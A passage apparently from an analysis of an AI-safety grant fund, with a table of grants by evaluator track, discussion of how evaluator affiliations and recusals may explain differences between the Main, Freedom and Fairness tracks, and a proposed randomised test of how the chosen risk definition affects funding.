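| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $0 | $83,000 | $0 | $117,000 |
| Forethought | $66,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 | $14,000 |

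The groups recommended very different grants, but their briefs explain only part of the difference. The Freedom Track's largest grant in the table went to MIRI, which is best known for warning that AI will kill everyone. The track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million in total, while applications that targeted freedom received $11.82 million from all sources. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom evaluators' money therefore went to projects that did not target freedom. The fund concluded that the distinctions between tracks had become less meaningful.

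Some of the differences may come from who the evaluators were. Two of the six Main Track evaluators, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves from its application. Kasirzadeh, whose account of accumulative risk is close to Kulveit's work, was one of three evaluators on the Fairness Track, which recommended nothing for Kulveit's group. The Fairness Track evaluators may have left the group's application to the Freedom Track, since evaluators discussed applications with one another.

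A funder could test how much the definition affects its grants by randomly assigning evaluators to two groups. One group would score applications by how much they reduce the chance of extinction, and the other by how much they protect the value of the future. Neither group would see the other's scores until both had finished. If the two groups chose mostly the same projects, the definition would have little effect on which projects get funded.
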